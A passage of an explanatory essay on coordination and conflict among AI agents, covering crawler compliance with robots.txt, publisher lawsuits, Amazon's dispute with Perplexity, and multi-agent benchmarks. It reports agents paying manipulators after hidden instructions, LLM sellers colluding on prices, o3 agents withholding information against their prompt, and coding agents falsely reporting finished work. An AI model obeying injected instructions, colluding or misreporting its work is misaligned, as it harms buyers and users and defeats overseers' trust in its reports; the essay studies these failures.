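| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
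| Applebot | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average, weighted by requests | – | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Average compliance fell as the rules became stricter, as one would expect if operators weigh a rule against what they lose by obeying it. The averages exaggerate the trend, though. Many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before being asked to, and a bot that stays out makes few requests, so disobedient bots count for more in the average. Incentives also don't explain the behavior of GPTBot, which obeyed the strictest rule perfectly but a milder one less than a third of the time.

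Some of the disobedience was ordinary miscoordination. In the tests of the two stricter rules, 15 of 47 bots never fetched the file, so they may have broken rules they hadn't read. Bots also check for changes at very different intervals. Google advises checking every 24 hours, but fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked again within a week. A clearer rule about when to check could help with that.

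It would not help with bots that give the name of a more welcome crawler, such as Googlebot. Kim and colleagues found signs of this among the bots that appeared to break the rules, so a low score may be unfair to the company whose name the bot used. Scrapers also often use browsers that run without a screen, and these usually don't identify themselves as any company's crawler. Those running Chrome scored 1 per cent on the strictest rule.

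Earlier evidence was more encouraging. Kim and colleagues describe a small study in which seven AI bots visited a site. Six obeyed, as their operators had promised, but Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, did not. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) lists one study that found that major AI crawlers generally complied and another that found only moderate compliance. These findings are compatible if well-known companies mostly keep their promises while lesser-known or disguised crawlers ignore the rules. But unless impostors account for Applebot's 4 per cent, that figure is a reason not to rely on promises.

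### Locks, prices and lawsuits

Publishers first responded by tightening their requests to AI crawlers in robots.txt. According to *terms.txt*, between April 2023 and April 2024 the share of text covered by these restrictions in large web collections used for training rose from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent. Among the most actively maintained sites, the figure was more than a quarter. GPTBot became the AI crawler that sites most often forbid by name and also the one they most often allow by name. *terms.txt* treats this as a sign that owners are trying to negotiate through a format that gives them no way to state a price.

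The next step was to change what the crawler could do. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and testing a scheme that charges them for each page. Other defences include puzzles for visitors, bans on particular network addresses, and tarpits, which feed a crawler an endless supply of fake pages. Kim and colleagues point out that AI can now solve the puzzles, which also annoy human visitors, and that a banned bot can return from a different address.

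Publishers also started to post machine-readable licensing terms. Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit and Yahoo, adds such terms to robots.txt, which previously had no way to express them. But crawlers can ignore a stated price, just as they can ignore a request to stay out, unless the publisher can refuse those that don't pay.

Others signed contracts or went to court. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April. News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million. They also cite a tally of 97 US copyright suits against AI companies by late March. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It later sued Perplexity, an AI search company, after repeatedly demanding that Perplexity stop copying articles.

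Robots.txt gives a publisher limited help in an American court. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had bypassed an access control by ignoring the file. A large publisher can sue for copyright infringement instead. A small site that can't reliably block crawlers or afford a lawsuit is close to the case where *q* is zero, and crawlers can take anything the site has to sell.

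### Who gains from the rule

Robots.txt addresses crawlers by name, so if a company uses one crawler for both search and AI, a site can't accept the first use and refuse the second. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare, which says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. The format favours companies that run both services, although nobody designed it to do so in 1994.

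In January 2025, the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to write a vocabulary that sites could use in robots.txt or on individual pages to state their preferences about uses such as model training. Its charter excluded enforcement. The group aimed to finish by August 2025 but published no standard that year, and its members disagreed about where search ends and AI use begins. The disagreement was partly about wording, but the choice of wording also affects which side has to give way. If an AI summary counts as search, a publisher that wants to appear in search results has to allow summaries too.

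Amazon and Perplexity are in a dispute over an even smaller detail, the user-agent string, a short text that every browser sends to websites to identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a string showing that the assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the assistant.

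Perplexity therefore had good reason not to send an accurate label. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity had refused to make its agents identify themselves. The two sides dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon first blocked the assistant. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat "bullying" and an attack on users' choice.

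Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar Californian law, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's machine and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon directly. The court expressly avoided setting general rules for AI agents, and a footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

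The court left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. A popup told Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Those conditions directly bind Amazon's customers, but Amazon's dispute is with the companies whose agents they use.

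Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a store's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages, and it has launched AI agents of its own. A rule that every agent must identify itself would increase transparency, but if stores may turn away any agent that does, it would also give them a veto over which assistants their customers use. If the law instead required stores to serve agents that identified themselves, Perplexity would have much less reason to hide. The technical standard would be the same in both cases, but whether agents followed it would depend on what stores could do with the information.

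### What a new channel can carry

Agents that follow a protocol perfectly can still use it against each other. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which AI agents for customers and businesses shared one protocol for finding each other, exchanging messages, making offers and paying. The agents had no trouble with the format, and when the search results were ideal, customers using the best models came close to the best possible outcome.

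Some businesses then tried to manipulate the customers' agents, for example by presenting false credentials or by hiding instructions in their messages telling the agents to pay them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but when given the hidden instructions, GPT-4o and some smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulators. Newer models may resist better, but the shared protocol delivered the attacks as effectively as the honest offers.

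The customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. This is poor judgement by the buyers rather than deception by the sellers, but it gives every seller a reason to spend money on speed instead of quality. Without changing the message format, a market could change its rules to hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order.

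Letting sellers communicate can hurt buyers even if every message is true. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had language models sell goods in a market where buyers and sellers could post prices at any time. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly. Their tendency to collude also varied by model, and changed when the researchers added oversight or had an authority figure press the sellers for results.

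Communication can help sellers who meet repeatedly settle on a high price, just as it can help agents sharing a fishery settle on limits to their catch. Models may find this strategy without any hint from their developers. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". Preventing agents from communicating would not always keep prices down, since Jurcys and Fenwick also cite research in which pricing agents built on language models drifted towards high prices on their own.

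### The cost of waiting

A standard can also do harm by taking the place of a stronger remedy. Suppose that an AI company would have to pay $1 million a month for licences if publishers could enforce an opt-out, and that a standards group takes two years to agree on one. The delay saves the company $24 million and loses the publishers the same amount, even if the company takes part in good faith and obeys the finished standard. The company has no reason to hurry, and the group may well mistake the company's slowness for ordinary technical caution.

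Do Not Track, a browser setting introduced around 2011, shows how long a clash of interests can be treated as a coordination problem. It sent websites a signal that the user didn't want to be tracked, and the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, formed a group to define how sites should respond. Advertisers made money from tracking, and American law didn't require them to honour the signal. When Microsoft decided in 2012 to turn it on by default in Internet Explorer, advertising groups said that it no longer expressed a user's choice and that they would ignore it. Most sites never honoured it, and the consortium closed the group in 2019. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically very similar, but California law requires businesses that receive it to stop selling the user's data. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by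 the state that included ignoring the signal.

It is hard to prove that Do Not Track delayed the law. Legislators might have done nothing in those years anyway, and its failure may have helped persuade some of them that a voluntary signal was not enough. The same uncertainty applies to robots.txt, since publishers were signing contracts and filing lawsuits while the IETF group was still discussing definitions. The risk of delay is greatest for people who can't pursue contracts or lawsuits alongside a standard, such as small publishers who can adopt a free standard but can't pay for lawyers.

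### When "miscoordination" includes the Prisoner's Dilemma

A loose definition can lead people to the wrong remedy before anyone writes a standard. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that every creator should have an AI agent to negotiate the use of their work. In their example, a novelist called Alice lets others analyse her books free of charge for non-commercial purposes but charges $0.10 for commercial use. A company's agent accepts her terms, proposes others or leaves, within a fraction of a second.

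They take miscoordination, conflict and collusion from Hammond and colleagues as the three ways such a market could fail. They first discuss miscoordination among agents with roughly the same objectives, but then widen the term to any case in which individually rational agents miss a deal that would benefit everyone. They cite the Prisoner's Dilemma as a classic model, though its players have different goals. Under the wider definition, almost every conflict is also miscoordination.

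In one of their examples, a dozen agents ask for the same work, Alice's agent raises the price because demand looks high, and all twelve refuse. The buyers want a low price and Alice wants a high one, so both sides have the usual incentive to misstate what price they would accept. A common format for offers would not remove that incentive.

In another case, Alice's agent offers a discount after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two. Publishing both rules would resolve the apparent mismatch and save this sale, but once buyers knew about the discount, they would all refuse three times to get it. The rule is useful to Alice partly because its secrecy helps her find out who will pay the full price.

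In the example of two co-authors, one author's agent grants a licence and the other's refuses. This could be a coordination failure or a clash of interests. If the authors agreed on terms and one agent has outdated instructions, sharing the latest version solves the problem. If one author wants the money and the other objects to AI, they need a rule about who decides.

For miscoordination, Jurcys and Fenwick call for "coordination architectures" that help agents reach stable and fair results. Someone who built only that, for agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, would have chosen the wrong remedy. Their full proposal avoids this mistake because it doesn't match remedies to failures at all. It applies three layers to every failure:

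- existing law, including contract, copyright and competition law
- technical protocols and audits, with safeguards for bargaining such as records of negotiations and access to benchmark prices
- institutions that watch the whole market and can, for example, require large operators to submit their pricing algorithms for review

The loose definition does little harm to the proposal because the proposal already includes enforcement. But the definition doesn't help in deciding which layer to build first, or which one a particular market could do without.

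A more serious difficulty is that the scheme depends on crawlers being unable to get the work any other way. Jurcys and Fenwick answer that creators would keep their content private by default, behind technical protection. That can work for new or specialised material, but not for books and articles that are already all over the web. They also accept that a single work is worth almost nothing to a company training a large model, so they expect more from carefully chosen collections and from uses after training. They point to Comet, which uses some publishers' content on agreed terms, as an early sign that their idea is practical. But Amazon's complaint concerns the same browser. Perplexity had a deal with those publishers and none with Amazon, so Comet's good conduct under the deal is weak evidence of what it would do without one.

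### What a voluntary protocol makes possible

A standard that can't settle a conflict may still be useful. Kim and colleagues could measure noncompliance only because robots.txt specifies in advance, in a fixed format, what each crawler should do. Without it, a publisher would have a record of visits but no agreed way to tell a permitted visit from a breach. Stein's point that a treaty has to define cheating also applies to websites.

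Courts and regulators need such definitions too. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, but for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer who relied on a website's ordinary-language terms, partly because he had not shown that machines could read them at the time of the copying. The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and the accompanying code of practice commits its signatories to follow robots.txt. A robots.txt file can therefore carry legal weight in Europe.

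A voluntary rule also separates the operators who are willing to follow it from those who aren't. Amazonbot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot all stayed out completely when the file disallowed them, at almost no cost to the site. That leaves fewer crawlers to block or sue, and makes it harder for the remaining operators to claim they didn't know the owner's wishes.

Identification is the weak point, because a site can hold a crawler to the rules only if it knows who runs it. The IETF has begun work on a way for bots to sign their requests cryptographically, which would stop a scraper from passing itself off as Googlebot. An operator that expects a site to block its crawler still has no reason to sign. The site could refuse all unsigned requests, but most of them come from people, and an assistant working in a person's browser can look much like a person.

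## When agents with the same goal fail

Agents that share a goal can still ignore each other's requests and break promises, because they misunderstand the job, lose track of it or can't tell what their partner has done. This can look selfish, so a developer may conclude that the agents' interests clash and start paying them to help or penalising them when they don't. Two experiments from 2026 studied teams with a shared goal, and one compared paying agents to help with giving them plain instructions.

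### Ten agents that could share for free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a simulated company in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one language model work for 20 rounds. The company's information is divided into 100 pieces, spread among the agents. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. In each round, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, and it keeps any piece it sends.

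An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, but the prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. An agent that follows the prompt should therefore always send pieces. A selfish agent has no direct reason to refuse, because sending a piece doesn't change its own revenue.

The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, answer every request and submit immediately. An agent that requests pieces in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. Simple programs that followed this policy averaged 204.

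Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025, five times each. Gemini-2.5-Pro finished 161 tasks, or 79 per cent of the optimum. OpenAI's o3 finished 34, or 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini finished 103. General capability did not predict the score, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

### Unwilling or unable?

A low score could mean that agents won't share or that they can't do the work. To tell these causes apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automated requests, the system asks every holder for whatever an agent lacks, and the agents only have to answer and submit. With automated replies, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to ask and submit. The table shows the number of tasks finished as a share of the optimum.

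| Model | Normal play | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash had trouble asking for things, since it did well once the system asked on its behalf. o3 could ask and submit almost perfectly, but reached only 15 per cent when the result depended on its answers to other agents. Yadav and colleagues conclude that a lack of cooperation limited o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini more than a lack of competence did.

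The agents' private notes support this for o3. Each agent wrote down its reasoning before it acted, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39 per cent of o3's notes and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market.

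An o3 agent that cared only about its own revenue might have had an indirect reason to bargain, because it could trade a piece it held back for one it needed. But all ten agents were copies of o3, and they finished between three and four tasks each instead of about twenty. Agents given the same instruction can still have different goals, so whether this counts as miscoordination or conflict depends on whether an agent's goal is the one in its prompt or the one its behaviour suggests.

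The case against o3-mini and GPT-5-mini is much weaker. If they were reluctant to share, more thorough requests should have helped or made no difference, yet both models did far worse with automated requests than without. Both also submitted fewer of the tasks for which they held all the pieces. Each submitted 95 per cent of these in normal play, but with automated requests o3-mini submitted 61 per cent and GPT-5-mini 71 per cent. Selfishness can't explain this, because a submission earns the agent $10,000. GPT-5-mini also answered 65 per cent of requests, up from 45 per cent. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained the telltale phrases, in runs where it averaged just 27 tasks.

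Overload seems a likelier cause. The automated system sent requests to every holder in every round, which probably left each agent with many more messages. Larger teams had similar trouble. Gemini-2.5-Pro submitted nearly all its ready tasks in a team of ten but only 73 per cent in a team of twenty, and DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks with twenty agents than with ten. Yadav and colleagues did not test overload directly, and automating the requests can't show whether agents were overloaded or unwilling, because either kind of agent would leave requests unanswered.

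### Instructions compared with bonuses

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies on every model. Explicit instructions told agents to request everything they needed, send information to agents that asked for it, and submit as soon as they could. A sharing bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of what a task earns. Limited visibility hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes.

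| Model | Tasks in normal play | Instructions | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| o3-mini | 103 | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | +2% | +1% | 0% |

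Yadav and colleagues read these results as support for matched remedies, with instructions for models that lack competence and bonuses for models that lack cooperation. Of the three models they had found to be limited by cooperation, only o3 fits this pattern. GPT-5-mini gained clearly more from instructions than from the bonus. o3-mini also gained more from instructions, but the difference was too small to be sure of, and it gained most when it could no longer see what the others earned. To explain GPT-5-mini's result, they describe the model as limited by competence, although the automation test had led them to describe it as limited by cooperation.

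The comparison also does not cleanly separate incompetence from withholding. The instructions addressed both, because they covered sending what others requested as well as asking and submitting. A better test would have given some agents only the advice on asking and submitting, and others only the advice on sending. The bonus is also partly an instruction, because a prompt that offers money for sharing implies that sharing matters.

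The agents' behaviour under each remedy makes the distinction even less clear. Instructions nearly doubled o3's output, but o3 answered slightly fewer requests than before (57 per cent, down from 60). It also submitted more of the tasks that were ready (73 per cent, up from 45). The bonus also raised o3's submissions, to 77 per cent, although it paid nothing extra for them.

In this experiment, a protocol worked better than an incentive for seven of the eight models. The exception was the only model with strong signs of bargaining. Even o3 finished only 100 of a possible 204 tasks with the bonus. Yadav and colleagues attribute the gap that remained after the instructions to the lack of a private reward for helping. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini-2.5-Pro stayed at about 80 per cent of the optimum even with the reward.

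### Coding agents that broke their promises

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more realistic case, software teamwork. It gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent adds one feature to the same program, working on its own copy, and the two can message each other at any time. The features are compatible but usually touch the same lines of code. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. If the merge or any of the tests fail, both agents fail the task.

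GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 28 per cent of tasks, while a single GPT-5 agent that wrote both features succeeded on 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 26 per cent in pairs and 47 per cent alone. Success also fell in larger groups, from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four on a subset of 46 tasks.

The difficulty of the programming doesn't explain the loss. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone, and the best models still failed about half the time when working in pairs. Pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents.

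The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but had no significant effect on whether the final program worked. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had conflicting edits 29 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for other pairs.

The agents were good at agreeing where to edit but poor at agreeing what the code should do. In one task, both agents had to add an option to the same function, which groups items in a list. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers. They never confirmed whether grouping should treat "CA" and "ca" as the same by default, and their code was incompatible.

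Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause. In 42 per cent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised or made a promise that its partner could not check. The other 26 per cent were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

A broken promise can look like bad faith even when the agent that broke it had nothing to gain. One agent promised to add two settings to a piece of code and then reported that it had added both. After the merge, one of them was missing and the tests failed, so the agent's own feature failed along with its partner's. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by breaking a promise to cooperate, but here breaking the promise could only turn a success into a failure. By Farrell and Rabin's criteria, the promise was both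 self-committing and self-signalling, so a rational agent would have kept it.

One agent received a warning in capital letters not to add its partner's code to its own branch, and replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) points out that between people this would be an outright insult. The merged program kept the wrong version and the tests failed, so the agent that overwrote its partner's work failed the task too.

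A developer can therefore check whether a broken promise signals a conflict by asking what the agent would have gained if nobody had noticed. Even if the agent's interests don't clash with its partner's, the developer may have reason to distrust its reports, because a model rewarded in training for reporting success may report work it never did.

### What newer models changed

In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare several later runs of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 does much better in pairs than GPT-5 did, but Claude Opus 4.6 shows no such gain, and a single agent still often beats two peers. They also audited the tasks and found 183 of the 652 task pairs faulty, usually because the hidden tests required something the task description left open or never mentioned. In one case, a setting was named "compress" in the description and "compression" in the test. The table includes results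 with and without the faulty pairs.

| Model and tasks | One agent writes both features | Two peers | Two agents, one in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all 652 pairs | 48.3% | 28.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5, all 652 pairs | 55.5% | 50.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5, 469 sound pairs | 66.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 sound pairs | 55.3% | 27.7% | – |

For GPT-5.5, the loss from working as peers shrank to 5 points, but unlike the GPT-5 agents, these agents could fetch each other's code through git, a version-control system, so they did not have to take each other's promises on trust. Access to git may matter more than the model. On a smaller set of 50 pairs, GPT-5.5 agents that could only send messages succeeded 13 times, compared with 28 times for peers that also had git and 24 times for one agent alone.

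Sharing code also caused failures. CooperBench (2026), a report by the benchmark's own team, describes peers that kept fetching each other's work until both submitted the same code, with one of the two features missing. Putting one agent in charge of combining the work resolved most conflicts. When these teams failed, it was usually because the lead combined the work incorrectly.

Timing remains a problem for newer models too. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a November study of coding agents that include Claude Opus 4.8, found that agents left about a third of their messages unread. They read only 21 to 23 per cent before their first edit, because they mainly checked for messages at the start and end of a turn. The study also reports many failures in which each agent's half passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked. Rewarding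 agents for sending more messages would not get the messages read in time, but requiring them to check their inbox before editing might.

Du and colleagues tried a more elaborate remedy. In their system, Relic, agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, and software enforces the rules that the team adopts. One rule blocks a change to shared code until a reviewer has compared it with the written specification and seen up-to-date tests. On the 47 pairs in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 peers using Relic succeeded 28 times, compared with 13 for ordinary peers and 26 for one agent. Relic also added peer review and a trial run of the combined code, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rules alone.

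Enforcement helped even though these agents had no opposing interests. Du and colleagues gave new teams either no rules, a set of rules as text, or the same rules with software to enforce them. The teams passed 25, 35 and 41 per cent of the tests respectively. When they added enforced rules to a single coding agent in another experiment, its average score rose from 64 to 71 per cent. The software blocked 40 of the agent's 2,215 actions, mostly because the agent had changed the code since last testing it. These blocks caught mistakes, since a lone agent has no partner to cheat, and they imposed no fines. This kind of check resembles the booking form that Reid and colleagues recommend, which holds up a trip until someone fills in the departure airport.

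### What a conflict remedy costs a team

A developer who treats teammates as rivals gives up some simple solutions. When agents share a goal, the developer can let one of them decide for all, because it has no reason to abuse the position. This worked well for GPT-5.5. The developer can also give the whole job to one agent. *TeamBench* (2026) found that teams help when single agents struggle but do harm when a single agent already performs well. Rival companies would need safeguards before they could accept either arrangement.

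Safeguards, even useful ones, take time and attention that the team needs for its work. In the main test of Relic, which used teams of eight, the models processed 70 per cent more text with the rule-making system, while the share of requirements the teams fully met rose from 14 to 20 per cent. Contracts with payment terms would add similar work, and agents that already want to cooperate would gain less from them.

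Bonuses can also cost more than they bring in. With the sharing bonus, Gemini-2.5-Pro finished about two more tasks than before, worth about $18,000. Its 163 tasks needed about 650 pieces. Even if only a tenth of those pieces came from another agent, the bonuses would have cost $65,000.

The bonus also led Gemini-2.5-Pro to send more unrequested information, raising its output from 108 to 126 pieces for every 100 requested. This did no harm in the game, where messages are free and the system cancels duplicates. In an ordinary workplace, agents would have to read the extra material, and overload may already have been part of the problem. An agent could also earn as much by sending ten useless pieces as by finishing a task, in which case the bonus would create a conflict of interests in a team that had none.

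Distrust is harder to measure but may do more damage. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models learn in training to doubt claims they can't verify, which protects them from dishonest users but hurts them in a team where each agent works on a separate copy. If they are right, a developer who mistakes broken promises for cheating and warns the agents about each other will make the most common failure worse, since agents already ignore plans that their partners have clearly explained.

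A little suspicion may be enough to stop agents with the same goal from cooperating. In Dafoe and colleagues' Stag Hunt, a warning that lowers a hunter's trust in its partner from 60 to 50 per cent makes hunting hare the better choice, even if the partner would have kept its word. Reid and colleagues advise distrusting unknown counterparties, which makes sense on the open internet. But a company that runs every agent on a team knows whose agents they are, and can let them see each other's work instead.

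Remedies for the two kinds of failure can sound alike, which makes this mistake easier. Stanford HAI reports that the CooperBench researchers want "contract-like agreements complete with signatures", which sounds like a business deal. In the paper itself, a signature appears to mean the line of code that gives a function's name and inputs. An agent that pastes this line into a message gives its partner something definite to build on, with no need to threaten a penalty.

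Finally, a penalty may not give the agents the shared rule they lack. In the example of two cars on a road with no rule, each driver gets 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. If each picks a side at random, they match half the time and average 0.5. Fining each driver 2 whenever they fail to match lowers that average to −0.5, but they still match only half the time because neither knows any more about what the other will do. Drivers that learn from experience might settle on a side sooner with the fine, but they would still have to find it by trial and error.

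A fine for keeping right would work at once, because it makes left the better choice whatever the other driver does. But someone has to choose left before setting the fine, and once both drivers know about that choice, each wants to follow it even without the fine. The same is true of Hammond and colleagues' drivers, who pulled over to opposite sides for an ambulance, and of the two coding agents that never settled whether "CA" and "ca" were the same. Both agents were already going to fail if their code didn't fit together, and a bigger penalty would not have helped either of them work out which default to use.

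## Why many failures need both kinds of remedy

Agents with different owners often don't know which rule to follow and also have an incentive to break whatever rule is chosen. They need both a shared rule and a penalty for breaking it, because neither remedy solves both problems. This is the strongest objection to giving each failure its own remedy.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to Stein and Snidal's division of international problems into those that need a shared rule and those that need policing. States can write almost any treaty on arms, trade or pollution in many ways, and they rank the versions differently, so they have to bargain over which one to adopt. Once they have agreed, most of them have some reason to cheat. A few agreements, such as air traffic guidelines, largely enforce themselves, but Fearon thinks they are rare. In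 his view, scholars had trouble deciding which simple game a real dispute resembled because disputes usually involve two games in a row, first something like the standards game and then something like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How a long future cuts both ways

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible deals, and each prefers a different one. In the bargaining stage, both hold out until one gives in. In the enforcement stage, they carry out the deal, and either can gain by cheating until the other notices.

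A deal between states is easier to enforce if they care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from it and lose more if the deal breaks down. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

Caring about the future has the opposite effect on bargaining. Say the first state gets *x* a year from its favourite deal and *y* from the other, while the second gets 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*. Going without a deal costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year, and both discount future payoffs at a yearly rate *r*. If neither gives in at once, the average delay before they agree is

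(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

In one of Fearon's examples, *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and both costs are 5, so the formula reduces to 1/(10*r*). States that discount the future by 10 per cent a year take one year on average to agree, compared with two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent. A patient state holds out longer because it expects to enjoy the better terms for a long time and loses little by conceding tomorrow instead of today.

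This complicates some remedies for conflict. A developer who gives agents lasting identities, so that reputation keeps them honest, may also make them haggle longer over their first agreement. Fearon's model suggests that shorter deals could partly solve this, because parties settle faster when a deal won't last long.

The long delays depend on the parties having only two deals to choose from. When the parties can propose any split and know how much waiting hurts each other, the standard models predict that they will agree immediately. When that information is private, delay can return, because waiting is the only way a party can show that it is able to hold out. Fearon suggests that states may find it hard to make new offers because each one needs support from ministries and interest groups at home. An AI agent can draft a compromise in seconds, so agents may have fewer long standoffs, at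 least when their owners let them compromise.

The model also predicts that nobody will bargain seriously over a deal that nobody could enforce. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors on its territory, and the United States used arms control talks mostly for propaganda. In the 1960s, satellites made it possible to count missiles from space. The two governments then bargained hard over which missiles to count and who would give way, and these disputes delayed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks more than fear of cheating did. Fearon warns that a researcher who studies only serious negotiations will therefore underestimate the enforcement problem, because that sample leaves out cases where enforcement looked so unlikely that serious talks never began.

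### What enforcement leaves undecided

Making cooperation an equilibrium does not guarantee that agents will choose it. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The table gives the agents' average total payoffs when each either always defects or cooperates until the other defects.

| | Column cooperates until betrayed | Column always defects |
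|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates until betrayed** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Row always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so Row's best choice depends on how far it trusts Column. Cooperating is better for Row only if it thinks Column is more than 25 per cent likely to cooperate. In general, if *d* is the chance of another round, the threshold is (1 − *d*)/*d*. At *d* = 0.9 it falls to about 11 per cent, so agents need less trust when the game is likely to last longer, but they still need some.

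Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium with a mediator, but agents can leave it more easily, because an agent loses nothing by delegating alone. The same is true of signing a contract that takes effect only if both sign.

Choosing between contracts is harder. Suppose two contracts both require the agents to cooperate, but Column pays Row 0.5 under the first and Row pays Column 0.5 under the second. Row gets 2.5 from the first and 1.5 from the second, Column gets the reverse, and each gets 1 if they sign different contracts. Both contracts are perfectly enforceable, yet the agents face the standards game again. In the equilibrium where each picks at random, they sign the same contract only 37.5 per cent of the time and each averages 1.375, less than the 1.5 it would get from its less favoured contract.

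In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues had the agents settle this choice by voting. Voting picks one of several workable arrangements, so under the common claim it is a remedy for miscoordination only. The good results for contracts and mediation therefore came with both kinds of remedy in place. The experiment did not compare voting with other ways of choosing, so it doesn't show how much the vote contributed.

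### When agents disagree about what is fair

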